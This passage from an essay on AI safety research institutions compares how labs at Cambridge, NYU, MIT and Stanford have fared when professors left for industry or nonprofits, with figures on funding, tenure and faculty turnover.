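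He was not recruited away by a company. Evitable argues that most current AI safety work probably won't be enough if aligning AI turns out to be hard, and a professor who agrees has a good reason to stop running a lab.

Krueger's Cambridge students seem to have done fairly well after his move. In April 2026 Anwar was in the final year of a Cambridge PhD, still supervised by Krueger and funded by two outside fellowships. Krasheninnikov, who had earlier worked with CHAI, had a second supervisor at Cambridge, Rich Turner. A third student had a co-adviser and a scholarship from Twitter, according to Computational and Biological Learning Lab's *Nitarshan Rajkumar*. Bush, a research assistant, went on to a doctorate at Oxford. These examples may make the outcomes look better than they were, because they include only people who stayed in research and kept a web page. But Cambridge had enrolled the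 PhD students and was responsible for their degrees whether or not Krueger stayed.

The lab itself did less well. Bush calls it the "Krueger AI Safety Lab", a name Cambridge could hardly keep without him. Mila's *David Scott Krueger* lists papers he wrote with Anwar and Krasheninnikov, so some of the research moved with him to Montreal. It lists only one current PhD student, whose principal supervisor is somebody else. Unless Krueger returns to Montreal and starts recruiting, the lab will probably end when his Cambridge students graduate.

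### Bowman's group at NYU

In *NYU is hiring alignment-interested researchers!*, Bowman announced a "CHAI-inspired research center" that would run experiments on large language models. Open Philanthropy paid for the first project, which drew on debate, a proposal in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers to help a person judge a question too hard to answer alone.

The Alignment Research Group opened in 2022 with about a dozen researchers. Bowman had already arranged to spend the following year as a visitor at Anthropic, and he warned applicants that he would be a less hands-on mentor that year than in later ones.

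Bowman has been on research leave from NYU since the summer of 2022 and hasn't returned full-time. His NYU page lists the end date as a question mark. NYU gave him tenure at around the time his group there opened. During his leave, he continued to advise research at the university but spent most of his time leading a team at Anthropic. The group had expected to take a couple more PhD students in its next admissions round, but Bowman then stopped recruiting for 2023–24 and 2024–25, and NYU's *Advising and Admissions* directed applicants to the group's other faculty. According to Foresight Institute's *Samuel Bowman*, he led the group from 2022 to 2024.

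The group is still active. NYU (2026) announced that in July 2026 Microsoft chose it for an international network of universities that work on AI safety and security, and gave it $25,000 with no restrictions. The announcement names Bowman and two assistant professors, He He and Mengye Ren, as the group's leaders. Bowman's listing looks like a courtesy, since by his own account he had already stopped leading the group.

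Microsoft's gift is small, enough to pay a postdoc for about three months at the minimum of $90,000 a year that the group offered in 2023. It is evidence that outsiders consider the group viable, but not that the group is thriving.

Bowman never expected the group to be much of an institution. He wrote in the post introducing it on NYU's website that university labs are "mostly just labels for clusters of people within existing departments". He meant the label to signal its members' commitment to working on serious risks from AI. A label is easy to keep if the people stay, and many of those at NYU had other groups to belong to. NYU Alignment Research Group's *Postdoc/Research Scientist Position in Language Model Alignment* said that the person hired would also join a machine learning lab with 18 principal investigators and a language group with five. Shi Feng, a postdoc co-advised by Bowman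 and He, has since become an assistant professor at George Washington University.

The NYU group's durability was tested less than Cambridge's, because Bowman kept his post and continued to advise people. Even so, applicants who could no longer work with him could apply to others in the same group.

### Hadfield-Menell's group at MIT

In May 2021, Hadfield-Menell, the lead author of CHAI's best-known early papers, had recently finished his PhD and was about to start at MIT, according to Imbue's *Dylan Hadfield-Menell, UC Berkeley/MIT* (2021). He alone heads the Algorithmic Alignment Group, which is part of a larger robotics and AI group in MIT's computer science laboratory.

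By July 2026 Hadfield-Menell was an associate professor. MIT often promotes people to that rank before deciding on tenure, so he may not have it yet. He was still inviting PhD applicants, and so many people wanted to meet him that he asked them to fill in a form.

The lab has several sources of money. Hadfield-Menell won an early-career fellowship from AI2050 in 2022, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Dylan Hadfield-Menell*. The same program gave Russell a fellowship. Hadfield-Menell also received money from a $14.5 million round in April 2022, according to Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems*. Some students bring their own funding. Stephen Casper, who had previously worked with CHAI, held a fellowship from the Future of Life Institute, according to his conference biography, SCAI's *Stephen Casper* (2025).

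Hadfield-Menell's line of research at Berkeley continued after he left the center. The Algorithmic Alignment Group's *Research* includes a 2025 paper on "open-universe" assistance games, which grew out of the problem he worked on there as a student. Other papers that year covered deepfake videos and the risks of AI models that anyone can download.

This is the healthiest of the single-professor labs here, but its founder has never left. Krueger's lab probably looked healthy in 2022 too.

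A donor could also handle that risk by spreading its money across many professors, as Open Philanthropy did in its 2022 funding round. It named 24 recipients, most of them professors at different universities, including Bowman and He, so the average grant was at most about $600,000, roughly a ninth of CHAI's founding grant. If one of those professors leaves, the donor loses only a small part of its investment. But none of them could build anything like CHAI with a grant of that size.

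### Three directors at Stanford

The Stanford Center for AI Safety has three faculty co-directors. Clark Barrett is a research professor of computer science, while Grace Gao and Mykel Kochenderfer are associate professors of aeronautics and astronautics. In October 2026 the center also listed an executive director, 18 affiliated professors, nine postdocs and 39 graduate students, including 33 PhD students.

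The center's founding date and donors are harder to establish. It employs a director of industry partnerships, so companies probably pay for some of its work.

The Stanford center would still have a leader if a director left, and its students already belong to many different professors' labs. But this arrangement also makes its mission looser. Four of the PhD students work on lunar positioning or navigation, and several others work on satellite positioning or self-driving vehicles. Only a few of the 39 students list AI alignment or the safety of language models as their topic, although aerospace safety is an old and serious subject, and some of its methods, such as formal verification, apply to AI. A center that needs to interest many professors can't ask them all to work on one founder's question, as CHAI more or less can.

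| Lab | Began | Home | Professors in charge | Known funders | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krueger's lab, Cambridge | 2021 | Engineering | 1 | Open Philanthropy, other AI safety donors | Winding down |
| Alignment Research Group, NYU | 2022 | Data science, computer science and linguistics | 3 named, 1 on leave | Open Philanthropy, Microsoft | Active |
| Algorithmic Alignment Group, MIT | About 2021 | Computer science | 1 | Open Philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences | Active and recruiting |
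| Center for AI Safety, Stanford | Unclear | Computer science and aerospace | 3 | Unclear | Active |

### What a department and tenure can't do

People who recommend the professor-led model tend to treat three separate advantages as one: a technical department, a tenured leader, and several professors who share the work. All four labs are in technical departments, but that didn't keep Krueger at Cambridge or Bowman at NYU. A department that values a professor's research will want to keep the professor, but it can't stop them from resigning.

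Tenure doesn't solve this either, because it limits NYU's power to dismiss Bowman but not his freedom to leave. If anything, tenure makes trying another job safer, because a professor can go on leave and come back. Bowman has now been away for more than four years. Others give up the post altogether. The mathematician Daniel Murfet, for example, left a tenured job to work on alignment at Timaeus, a research organization outside the universities.

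Of the three advantages, only having several professors helps the lab after a leader leaves. If each professor independently has a 5% chance of leaving in any year, a lab with one professor has a 60% chance of keeping that professor for ten years, and a lab with three has a 94% chance of keeping at least one.

Professors who lead a lab together may not decide independently whether to leave, because those who work on the same problem attract offers from the same few companies, often in the same year. Two of CHAI's three founding computer scientists at Berkeley took senior industry jobs, so having three founders protected the lab less than it would have if their decisions were independent. Stanford's lab may be safer because its leaders come from both aerospace and computer science, and a company that wants an expert in language models has less use for one in lunar navigation.

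The professors who remain also have to want to keep the lab going. Professors He and Ren had a reason to, because they were already part of the NYU group. But both are assistant professors and will need to win tenure or find other jobs.

Krueger's lab had one professor and is winding down, while Bowman's had three and has survived. One would expect this if sharing the work helps a lab survive a professor's departure, but two departures are weak evidence. Krueger also changed universities and Bowman didn't, and that alone might explain the difference.

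### How often AI professors leave

Good recent figures on how many professors leave are scarce, and the numbers people usually quote measure something else. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025), a review of how AI research has changed, cites a finding that 70% of new PhDs go directly into industry. That figure counts graduates, who would have left their professors' labs anyway, but it does mean that universities have fewer candidates to replace a professor who leaves. For comparison, eight of the 18 CHAI graduates whose careers are known (44%) went to companies, though that is a very small sample.

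*Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls the migration of AI researchers to industry "well-documented", but its own figures cover funding and model production. In 2021 the US government allocated $1.5 billion to academic AI research outside defense, and Google spent as much on DeepMind alone. By 2024 companies were producing 90% of notable AI models. These figures explain why a professor might want to leave, but they don't show how many do.

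*Developing Strategies to Increase Capacity in AI Education* (2025) provides more direct evidence from experts on AI education, who said that universities struggle to hire AI faculty because they compete with each other and with industry. They also said that shortages and turnover leave the remaining professors with more to teach in a subject that keeps changing. This is testimony from people who would like more resources, and it doesn't include a rate of departure, but it is consistent with what happened at Berkeley and NYU.

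By a rough count, eleven professors have led one of the four labs discussed here or were among CHAI's three founding computer scientists at Berkeley. At least three of them (Abbeel, Dragan and Bowman) have taken major jobs at AI companies, and Krueger has gone on leave to run a nonprofit. The eleven aren't a random sample, so the proportion doesn't apply to AI professors in general.

None of the three who went to companies seems to have given up a university post. A study that measured the trend by counting resignations would therefore record no losses to industry, even though all three have much less time for students.

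Professors in a technical department are especially likely to get job offers from companies. Companies will pay for the skills that make computer scientists respect a safety researcher, and they can offer computers and unreleased models that no department has. A philosophy faculty may be a worse place for AI safety research, but its members generally get fewer such offers.

### The case for part-time industry jobs

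A professor who also works at a company can bring resources back to the university, most obviously computing power. In 2023 the NYU group promised its postdoc access to more than 30 high-end graphics processors "on a good day", shared with the other labs, plus some cloud computing. That is plenty for many experiments but very little by a frontier company's standards.

Students can also go to companies that have the computing power they need. One machine learning group at NYU lists three past members from universities in Switzerland, the United States and the Netherlands whom Meta's AI research lab hosted during their PhDs. Two current students split their time between the company AmiLabs and French research institutions. Of the group's own recent PhD graduates, one went to ByteDance, another joined the startup Reflection AI, and a third took an academic fellowship. The experts on AI education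 also wanted more partnerships with industry, so that teaching would keep up with the field.

Contacts at AI companies may help an AI safety lab even more than access to the companies' computers. When Bowman introduced his group, he recommended Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind to readers looking for jobs in the field, along with the nonprofit Redwood Research and Jacob Steinhardt's lab at Berkeley. A student whose adviser works at one of those companies has a good chance of hearing what its researchers need and which problems they have already solved.

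The benefits come with conditions, because the company owns what its employees and visitors make. Bowman wrote a paper during a Google internship, and he still tells people who ask for help with it that he and his co-author could not take any code or data with them. A visiting PhD student might be unable to continue a project after leaving, or might have to wait for permission to publish it.

The arrangement also has to be part-time in practice. A professor who spends a day a week at a company can admit students and meet with them. Bowman spent most of his time at Anthropic and stopped taking new students. If his last students started in 2022 and take five or six years, they will finish in 2027 or 2028. He could remain an NYU professor with valuable contacts at Anthropic after that, but he would have no PhD students to share them with.
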